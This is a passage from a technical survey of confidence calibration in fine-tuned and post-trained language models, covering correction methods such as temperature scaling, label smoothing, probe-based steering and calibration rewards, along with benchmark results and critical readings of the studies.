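Temperature scaling is the most common correction. It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Run the model on them once and store its logits.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on these examples when it divides all the logits.
4. Divide the logits of every future input by the same T.

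Suppose a classifier with two labels gives 100 held-out answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 75 are right. The average log loss is 0.655 at a temperature of T = 1, 0.562 at T = 2 and 0.576 at T = 3. The minimum is at T = 2, where the confidence becomes 0.75, matching the accuracy. The same temperature would turn a confidence of 0.99 on a future input into 0.91.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best temperature if the model gets at least one held-out example wrong and doesn't give every label the same score on every example. If the model gets them all right, which could easily happen with a small held-out set, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the procedure would make the model certain of everything. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

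Temperature scaling repairs a model's calibration by minimising log loss, which training had already minimised. The usual explanation is that the network has millions of adjustable numbers and can overfit its training examples, whereas the temperature is a single number fitted to fresh examples and can hardly overfit them. Mattei and Loureiro caution that theoretical work on simpler models suggests a more complicated relationship between overfitting and overconfidence. They trace the method to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used it to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes were calibrated. If the best temperature is 1, no other temperature would improve the probabilities.

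Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, fits two numbers instead of one. For a classifier with two labels and a single score z, the corrected probability is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

With b = 0 and a = 1/T, this is temperature scaling. A nonzero b shifts all the probabilities towards one label. Suppose half of a spam filter's training messages were spam, but only a tenth of the messages in a real inbox are. A score of 2.2 corresponded to a 0.9 probability of spam in training but should correspond to about 0.5 in the inbox, and b = −2.2 makes that correction. Unlike a temperature, b can change the model's answers as well as its confidence.

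Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. The algorithm sorts the held-out answers by confidence and merges neighbours whenever their accuracies are in the wrong order. For example, four groups of equal size might have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracies of 60%, 80%, 70% and 90%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them and assigns 0.75 to both. Isotonic regression can correct errors of almost any shape, but it can also fit chance patterns in the held-out answers.

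Guo and colleagues compared these methods on their 110-layer image network. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3, histogram binning to 2.7 and isotonic regression to 5.0. Matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits, raised ECE to 25.5. With 100 labels, it has 10,100 numbers to fit, and they had only 5,000 held-out images. Mattei and Loureiro report that later versions with safeguards against overfitting can compete with temperature scaling. In Guo and colleagues' tests on text, temperature scaling had less of an advantage. On film reviews, for example, it reduced ECE from 6.63 to 1.84, while isotonic regression reduced it to 1.65.

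All of these methods assume that future inputs resemble the held-out examples.

### Correcting the training itself

Developers can also change the training to make models less confident. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the right label below 1 and divides the difference among the other labels. With three labels and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target [1, 0, 0] becomes [0.9, 0.05, 0.05]. If the model splits the remaining probability equally between the other two labels, the loss is 0.394 when it gives the right label 0.9 and 0.539 when it gives it 0.99, so training no longer pushes confidence towards 1.

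The drawback is that the targets are deliberately wrong. If the true probability of a label is 0.98, its average target is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.883, so a model that learned its targets perfectly would be underconfident by about 10 percentage points.

Focal loss instead reduces the weight of examples that the model already handles well. If p is the probability of the right label, the loss is

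−(1 − p)^γ × ln p

where γ is a positive number that the developer chooses. With γ = 3, an example at p = 0.9 keeps only a thousandth of its ordinary log loss, while one at p = 0.2 keeps about half. Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. With two labels and γ = 3, a model that knew one label had a probability of 0.9 would minimise its expected loss by stating about 0.65. Both methods therefore help by introducing an error in the opposite direction from the usual one, and whether the two errors cancel depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise have been.

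An ensemble lowers confidence most where its copies disagree. For example, if three copies give a label 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2, the average is 0.7. Fine-tuned copies disagree only to a limited extent because they all start from the same pre-trained weights, and only the output layer added for the new task starts from random values. Kim and colleagues still found that ensembling reduced ECE on the discussion posts from 11.4 to 7.5 with a tenth of the training data, and from 9.5 to 7.9 with all of it. Accuracy also rose in both cases.

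### Temperature scaling or label smoothing?

Desai and Durrett tested temperature scaling and label smoothing on the same three tasks, fitting every temperature on in-domain examples. The table shows RoBERTa's ECE.

| Test set | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Smoothing and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in domain) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
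| QQP (in domain) | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| SWAG (in domain) | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 11.40 |
| MNLI (out of domain) | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| TwitterPPDB (out of domain) | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 5.31 |
| HellaSWAG (out of domain) | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

In domain, temperature scaling was clearly better. Label smoothing made calibration worse on all three tasks, as one would expect if the model had little overconfidence to cancel. (Fitting a temperature to the smoothed model made it worse still. This is strange, because a temperature below 1 should correct underconfidence.)

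Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective out of domain. When BERT's results are included, label smoothing beat ordinary training in five of the six out-of-domain cases. But it beat ordinary training with temperature scaling in only three, and most of its average advantage came from HellaSWAG.

The fitted temperatures help explain this pattern. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so the SNLI temperature nearly suited MNLI. But the best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so the SWAG temperature barely reduced overconfidence on HellaSWAG. Finding the value of 2.77 required labelled examples from HellaSWAG. Label smoothing lowers confidence by a roughly fixed amount whether or not the domain has changed, which happened to suit HellaSWAG. Developers who don't know how much future inputs will differ from the training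 data can't be sure that either method will work on those inputs.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning significantly worsened the calibration of various open models, and that label smoothing during this training could preserve it. Smoothing had much less effect in some settings, which they link to the size of a model's vocabulary and internal representations. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports increased overconfidence in every language tested, and also uses label smoothing as a remedy.

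### Which model, size, correction and loss?

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison of 120 combinations on three tasks. Each task had one test set from the training domain and one from another domain: film reviews and Yelp reviews, MNLI and SNLI, and SWAG and HellaSWAG.

Xiao and colleagues compared five models, and ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE in every setting. Unlike the others, it is pre-trained to spot words that another model has replaced. BERT, which had by far the smallest pre-training corpus, was the worst calibrated in domain. XLNet's calibration deteriorated most on new domains. They suggest that the pre-training corpus and task caused these differences, but they couldn't vary either one separately.

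Larger versions of the models were better calibrated out of domain but slightly worse in domain, except on SWAG, where they were better in both.

Among the corrections, temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout (which averages several runs of one network with random parts switched off) and then ensembles of five copies. A method that puts probability distributions on the last layer's weights made calibration worse.

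They compared loss functions only on the smaller BERT, where label smoothing, focal loss and a loss with an added penalty for miscalibration gave better calibration than log loss or the Brier score. But Kim and colleagues found that training with the Brier score lowered RoBERTa's ECE on all three of their datasets, so how much the Brier score helps seems to depend on the model and the data.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using ELECTRA, choosing a large model if resources allow, applying temperature scaling, and fine-tuning with focal loss. Their ECE measurements support the first three recommendations, with the exception noted for large models in domain. The case for focal loss is weaker because it rests partly on out-of-domain detection. They treat both out-of-domain detection and selective prediction as implicit tests of calibration.

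Neither is a good test of calibration. For selective prediction, they count the share of all pairs of answers in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. Ignoring ties, this share equals

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − AUROC)

The measure depends on both accuracy and ranking, but not on calibration. A model with 95% accuracy and a random ranking scores 0.024, which is better than the 0.032 of a model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8. ELECTRA's good result on this measure may therefore largely reflect its low error rate.

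The goal in detection is for models to be less confident on the new domain than on the old one. But all the detection scores were poor on Yelp reviews and SNLI. The paper suggests this is because the models were still accurate on those datasets. If so, well-calibrated models would also be confident there, and would therefore get poor detection scores. Focal loss had the best detection scores, but its ECE was only competitive with the other good options.

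Kong and colleagues make a similar choice when they define calibration on unfamiliar inputs as giving every label the same probability. Their unfamiliar texts come from categories the classifier has never seen, so none of its labels is right. Equal probabilities are sensible for such texts and make them easier to detect, but would be badly miscalibrated for a Yelp review that the classifier labels correctly.

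Their training method has two parts. One blends pairs of training examples and their labels, so that the model's predictions change more gradually between labels. The other moves examples far enough from the training data to resemble unfamiliar text, and trains the model to give all labels equal probabilities on them. On posts from 20 discussion groups, the method lowered BERT's in-domain ECE from 11.6 to 4.4 without changing its accuracy. Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 8.2, and label smoothing lowered it to 6.2.

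### Preserving what the model learned in pre-training

The corrections so far treat a fine-tuned language model like any other classifier. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) ask whether fine-tuning destroys useful features the model learned in pre-training.

RoBERTa is pre-trained to fill in hidden words. He et al. hid 15% of the words in seven collections of text and found that the pre-trained model filled them in with an ECE between 2.7 and 7.5 points. With half of the words hidden, the ECE was still between 4.3 and 10.1 points.

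They then fine-tuned the model to recognise paraphrases on Quora and tracked its average confidence on three kinds of text. Confidence rose on Quora questions, on tweets and even on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with the task. On Wikipedia text it was the highest of the three and reached nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. The internal representations of different domains also became harder to tell apart. (The Wikipedia result concerns detection more than calibration, since the task has no right answer for such text. The overconfidence on tweets is a real calibration error.)

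If forgetting pre-trained features causes the miscalibration, preserving them should help. He and colleagues tested several ways to do that. One trains only a small LoRA adapter, as in the test described earlier. Another, Mixout, randomly resets some weights to their pre-trained values during training. Their own method, joint training, teaches the model the new task while also training it to match the original model's probabilities for hidden words in Wikipedia articles. The table shows RoBERTa's ECE without temperature scaling.

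| Training method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint training | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |
| Joint training and label smoothing | 1.48 | 1.90 | 0.77 | 2.21 | 1.20 | 1.62 |

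Joint training reduced ECE on tweets from 10.09 to 1.27. Neither temperature scaling nor label smoothing came close to that in Desai and Durrett's tests. Joint training was at most a point less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas LoRA lost between 2 and 4 points in domain. When label smoothing was added to joint training, ECE was at most 2.21 on all six test sets.

These results fit the idea that forgetting causes the overconfidence, but they don't prove it. Most of these methods also limit how closely the model can fit its training examples, and Chen and colleagues found that confidence rises with the number of trainable parameters. LoRA might therefore help just because it trains fewer parameters. Joint training is better evidence for the role of pre-trained features, because it leaves all the weights free to change. However, it requires text like the pre-training data, which isn't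 always available.

### Training a second model to predict errors

Unlike temperature scaling, which uses only the logits, a correctness predictor can also use the input. Chen and colleagues built one from held-out examples by recording the original text, the first model's answer and whether that answer was right. They trained a second T5 to output "True" or "False" given the text and the answer, and used the probability of "True" as the new confidence. They also tried a small network that takes the first model's internal activations as input, and versions in which the first model is trained to predict whether its own answers are right.

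The table shows their results for a T5 trained on Amazon reviews. The last column is for film reviews from a different dataset, SST-5. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Source of confidence | ECE, Amazon | Average confidence, right answers | Average confidence, wrong answers | ECE, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9 | 97 | 82 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.4 | 92 | 73 | 4.9 |
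| Small network | 5.1 | 91 | 91 | 14.7 |
| Second T5 | 20.7 | 77 | 3 | 38.7 |

The second T5 separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the original confidence did, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. It gave answers on the Amazon test set an average confidence of 70%, although 91% were right. Its ECE was higher than temperature scaling's on eight of the nine test sets, and higher than the uncorrected model's on seven.

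Chen and colleagues conclude that learned predictors significantly reduce overconfidence, and that the higher ECE on new domains may be reasonable because accuracy is lower there. Lower accuracy justifies lower confidence, but ECE already accounts for accuracy. On the film reviews, the second T5 averaged 35% confidence in answers that were right 70% of the time. A fairer conclusion is that the second model's score is much more informative but still needs recalibrating. Platt scaling could recalibrate it without losing the separation, at least for inputs like the held-out ones.

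By contrast, when Chen and colleagues trained the small network on their smallest set of examples, its ECE on Amazon reviews was only 1.7, but its average confidence was 90.4% for both right and wrong answers. Its confidence reflected little more than its overall accuracy, much like the constant forecasts described earlier.

They also found that, after the same training, a separate T5 judged the answers about as well as the original model did, so success at this task is not evidence that a model has special access to its own uncertainty. Both models need a large set of labelled answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers with few labels have to decide how many to use for the predictor instead of the classifier.

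### Low calibration error from superficial cues

A classifier can be calibrated and still rely on cues that don't hold in other data. Suppose 95% of the stories containing the word "oil" in a news dataset are about business. A model that labels those stories "business" with 0.95 confidence is calibrated on that dataset. On a new source where most stories containing "oil" are about foreign policy, the same model would be badly overconfident.

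Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for such cues in five fine-tuned models on eight datasets. They counted an answer as relying on a shortcut if the three words or word pieces that contributed most to it were among the 5% most strongly associated with that label in the data. On AG News, a set of news stories, all five models had an ECE of about 1 point, yet 92% to 97% of their answers relied on shortcuts by this definition.

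They also argue that models with better calibration tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the evidence for that is poor. Their definition counts "awesome" as a shortcut to a favourable review, although the word is a good reason for that label. Some of the calibration errors are also hard to believe. On film reviews with two labels, they report ECEs of 44 to 47 points for models with accuracy scores (F1) between 0.90 and 0.95. A model that accurate could only have such an error if it gave nearly all its correct answers a confidence close to 0.5, which fine-tuned models rarely do. The errors may be this large because the calculation used the probability of "favourable" as the confidence even when the model answered "unfavourable".

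Better evidence comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat simple rules, such as assuming that one sentence implies another if they share most of their words. Chen and colleagues trained a T5 model on MNLI, where its ECE was 8.4 points before temperature scaling and 2.8 after. On HANS, the same model was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, but its average confidence was 92%. Temperature scaling lowered that confidence only to 84%, leaving an ECE of 29 points.

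## What post-training does to calibration, and how it is corrected

The GPT-4 technical report (OpenAI, 2023) includes two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Based on the probabilities of the answer letters, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. An average error of 7 percentage points is modest, but it is about ten times the base model's. Later studies of post-training still cite the two plots.

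### Why rewards need not preserve probabilities

Pre-training minimises log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whole responses, for example when people prefer them or the final answer is correct.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in some group, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. Log loss is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Now suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. A model that samples its answers with those probabilities earns an average of

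0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

but one that always answers A earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The same happens if A and B are two responses and 60% of people prefer A.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it. With the usual penalty, the probabilities that maximize reward minus penalty are the original ones multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled to sum to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.92.

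Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states as part of its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward based only on correctness does not discourage confident errors. A right answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model says it is 60% or 100% sure, and a wrong answer gets 0 in both cases.

Preference training can also encourage confidence directly. It often relies on a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to give confident responses higher scores, whether or not the responses are correct.

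*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers only. As expected, the model's average confidence rose, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it became almost equally sure of every answer. This agrees with the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which training on example responses did little harm to calibration but preference training did a lot.

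### The training or the chat format?

Post-trained models usually receive their prompts in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Most comparisons with base models therefore change both the training and the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026) separated the two effects in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by also testing post-trained models with the plain prompt they gave the base models.

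The study used six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and questions from MMLU. It measured confidence in four ways: from the probabilities of the answer letters, from P(True), by asking the model for a percentage, and by asking it for a phrase ranging from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the ECE averaged over the six pairs.

| Source of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
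|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Most of the damage to calibration came from post-training itself, and the chat format added a little more. Post-training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points with the plain prompt. The damage to calibration varied widely between models. With answer letters and the chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama model but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma.

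The figures for stated confidence look worse than they would in ordinary use. Each model rated all four options for every question, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that states 86% for every option would have an ECE of 0.61. A user would normally ask only about the answer the model chose, which is right far more than 25% of the time.

They then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. On average, the models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. This is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users.

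This suggests, as a remedy, presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it and then asking for a confidence. On MMLU, putting the answer in the user's message lowered ECE by 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with phrases. ECE also fell on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options, with average reductions of 0.06 to 0.18. For GPT-5.2, the reductions on MMLU were 0.08 to 0.11. The method needs no retraining, and the versions with percentages and phrases work on any chat model.

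Putting the answers in the user's message doesn't make the models consistent. The confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% with the answers in the user's message, depending on how the confidence was obtained, and to between 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's message. The largest Llama model's stated confidence hardly improved on MMLU. The wording also differed slightly between the two versions, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the change of speaker may not explain the whole effect.

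### When stated confidence and token probabilities disagree

Stated confidence is itself generated text, so it can differ from the token probabilities in both calibration and ranking.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the question set HotpotQA with a reward for correct answers. The trained model was right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as a model with the same accuracy that always says 100%. The token probabilities of the same answers were almost as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but they had an AUROC of 0.72, so they could help a user find the doubtful answers when the stated confidence could not.

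Whether verbalised confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated depends on the model and the prompt. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that verbalised confidence was better calibrated in models trained on human preferences. In the June 2026 study, the probabilities of the answer letters had much lower calibration errors than verbalised confidence, although the test with all four options puts verbalised confidence at a disadvantage. Token probabilities are least useful when a model reasons before it answers, because the final answer then mostly copies the reasoning.

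In March 2026, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of poor verbalised confidence in the models' internal activations. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

1. Give the model each question 50 times and record how often it answers correctly.
2. Train a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.
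3. In a separate prompt, ask the model only how confident it is that it could solve the problem, and train a second probe to predict the number it states.
4. Compare the directions in activation space that the two probes use.

Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence. But the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 if they were identical, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state an accurate confidence but does not use it.

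(In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular, and two probes can make similar predictions from different directions. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, and random sets gave about 79 degrees. This is better evidence that the two signals are mostly separate.)

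Miao and Ungar also calculated the confidence and accuracy directions by subtracting the average activations for low confidence or accuracy from those for high. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two directions were slightly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, they were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt has the model state its confidence before it solves the problem, and they took the activations before it had written anything. The cause must therefore be the instruction to do both tasks, not the reasoning itself.

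To correct the stated confidence, they recalibrated the first probe's estimate with isotonic regression and used the result as the target for each question. They then added a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's activations, choosing the multiple that should make the stated number match the target. The table shows the ECE on competition mathematics, in percentage points.

| Model | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
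|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The error shrank by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it averages 50 stated confidences for each question, and it requires access to the model's activations. A developer with that access could also show users the probe's recalibrated estimate directly, since that estimate is the source of the accurate information.

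Directions taken from base models also changed the stated confidence of their post-trained versions. For Llama, they could lower stated confidence from 88% to 11% or raise it to 96%. Post-training had therefore not erased the confidence direction. Whether any of these findings hold for much larger models is unknown.

### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study, with its analysis plan published in advance, of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across all question sets, the models' verbalised confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

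Although the average doesn't show it, the models were overconfident on difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time, and nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a new test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that this prediction is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for each prediction, so the test can compare every stated confidence with that probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. Almost all the uncertainty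 is aleatoric, because nobody could do better than the life tables with only this information.

The models' confidence rose too little as the task got easier. Their average stated confidence was 34% for predictions within 1 year, when the true probability was about 10%, and 81% for predictions within 20 years, when the true probability was 92%.

The next table shows five of the models. The last column is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. It is 0 if confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and about 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty.

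| Model | Average true probability | Average stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

All five models predict about equally well, with averages close to the best possible 56.8%, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of ten. Claude Haiku 3 makes sensible predictions but states roughly the same confidence whether they must be within one year of the correct answer or within twenty.

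The five reasoning models in the study had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The chat models were also told to reason step by step, so written reasoning alone cannot explain the difference. Several of the chat models were older or smaller, so the closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model and had ECEs of 0.031 and 0.124. The reasoning models also stated more precise confidences, 61% of which were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models.

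(The overall figure of 9 points of overconfidence depends on the mix of hard and easy questions. The researchers also dropped every question that any of the models had failed to answer in the required format, which left 86 of the 230 law school questions. Among the answers they excluded were 54 in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", and these may have been cases of appropriate doubt.)

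### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the newest models of any large comparison. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which are kept private so that they cannot end up in training data. A quarter of the questions are about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter are precise calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100. A human volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

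The table covers six of the models and the volunteer. The last column is accuracy times error rate, the Brier score each would get if its stated confidence always equaled its average accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
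| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The example is not very strong, because its Brier score is tied with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and the ECEs of the two overlap between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show the difference much better. Both were right on 69% of the questions, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high, and its stated confidence was no more useful than a constant 69% would have been.

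The last two columns also show how informative the confidences are after removing the advantage of higher accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 improved its Brier score by 0.079 compared with using a constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer improved by 0.103, more than any of these models.

Another baseline in the study is the Brier score of 0.1875 from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models scored worse, but this baseline is misleading. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated and far more useful than a random guesser, yet its Brier score is 0.24. The random guesser scores better because it is wrong 75% of the time, which makes its errors easier to predict.

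(With 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would also show an ECE of several percentage points by chance, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. And the models were right on the unknowable questions more often than the 25% they stated, which the study describes as underconfidence. Since nobody could know these answers, the options themselves probably contained hints.)

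Calibration does not improve steadily from one release to the next. The ECE rose from 0.124 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.141 in Opus 4.5, then fell to 0.069 in Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst calibration of all 15 models, although it was among the newest. These results are therefore a poor guide to models released since.

### Recalibrating with labels, or with the base model

Temperature scaling works on post-trained models much as it does on fine-tuned classifiers, if their token probabilities are available. However, many answers have a confidence of exactly 1, and recalibration can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports a confidence of 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o mini and 22.7% for GPT-4o. Average calibration can still be good. With the paper's recalibration method, GPT-4o's ECE was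 at most 4.8 percentage points on every benchmark.

This kind of recalibration requires labelled examples, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's confidence instead of labels. They run the base and post-trained models on unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

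Suppose that for a question with four options, the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, while the post-trained model gives A 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Applying a temperature of 2.35 to the post-trained model restores the base model's distribution.

The method fails when the two models choose different answers. If the post-trained model gives C a probability of 0.97 instead, fitting lowers this toward the base model's 0.1. But the top option's probability can't fall below 0.25 at any temperature, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. Even a modest number of such questions can make the fitted temperature too high and the post-trained model underconfident. The base model's confidence in A is also weak evidence of whether C is right.

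Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 percentage points to 8.6, slightly lower than the 9.8 from temperature scaling with labels. The guide can also be the base version of a different model. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2 to 7.0.

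The method assumes that the base model's confidence is accurate on the questions where the models agree, which its overall calibration does not guarantee. Agreement from a second, better model is further evidence that an answer is right, so the base model's confidence may be too low on these questions. The error may partly cancel out, because the same temperature also applies to the questions where the models disagree, and the post-trained model is probably less accurate on those.

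### Choosing the temperature for sampled answers

Semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning, depends on how varied the samples are. Earlier work usually fixed the sampling temperature at a value such as 0.5. Lamb and colleagues instead fitted a single temperature to the tokens of correct answers in a calibration set and sampled at that temperature. They tested this on three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using seven ways to calculate semantic confidence. Some of these weight the answers by their probabilities instead of counting them.

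The fitted temperature consistently improved calibration, as expected. Temperature scaling hardly affects the ranking of a classifier's answers, but here it also improved ranking because confidence depends on a small number of samples. Suppose a model's top answer has a probability of 0.95 for one question and 0.8 for another, with a single alternative in each case. At a temperature of 0.5, ten samples all agree 97% of the time for the first question and 55% of the time for the second, so both questions will often have a semantic confidence of 1. At a temperature of 1, the samples all agree only 60% and 11% of the time, so the two confidences are more likely to differ.

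Lamb and colleagues also tried more flexible methods, including one that predicts a separate temperature for each token, but these did worse. Their explanation is that such methods use much of their flexibility to fit filler words, which are frequent but have little effect on an answer's meaning, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The corrections so far leave the training as it is. Damani and colleagues change the reward instead, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses how uncertain it is and states a confidence q. Its reward is

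1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

This is the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as calculated earlier. The expected reward is therefore

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

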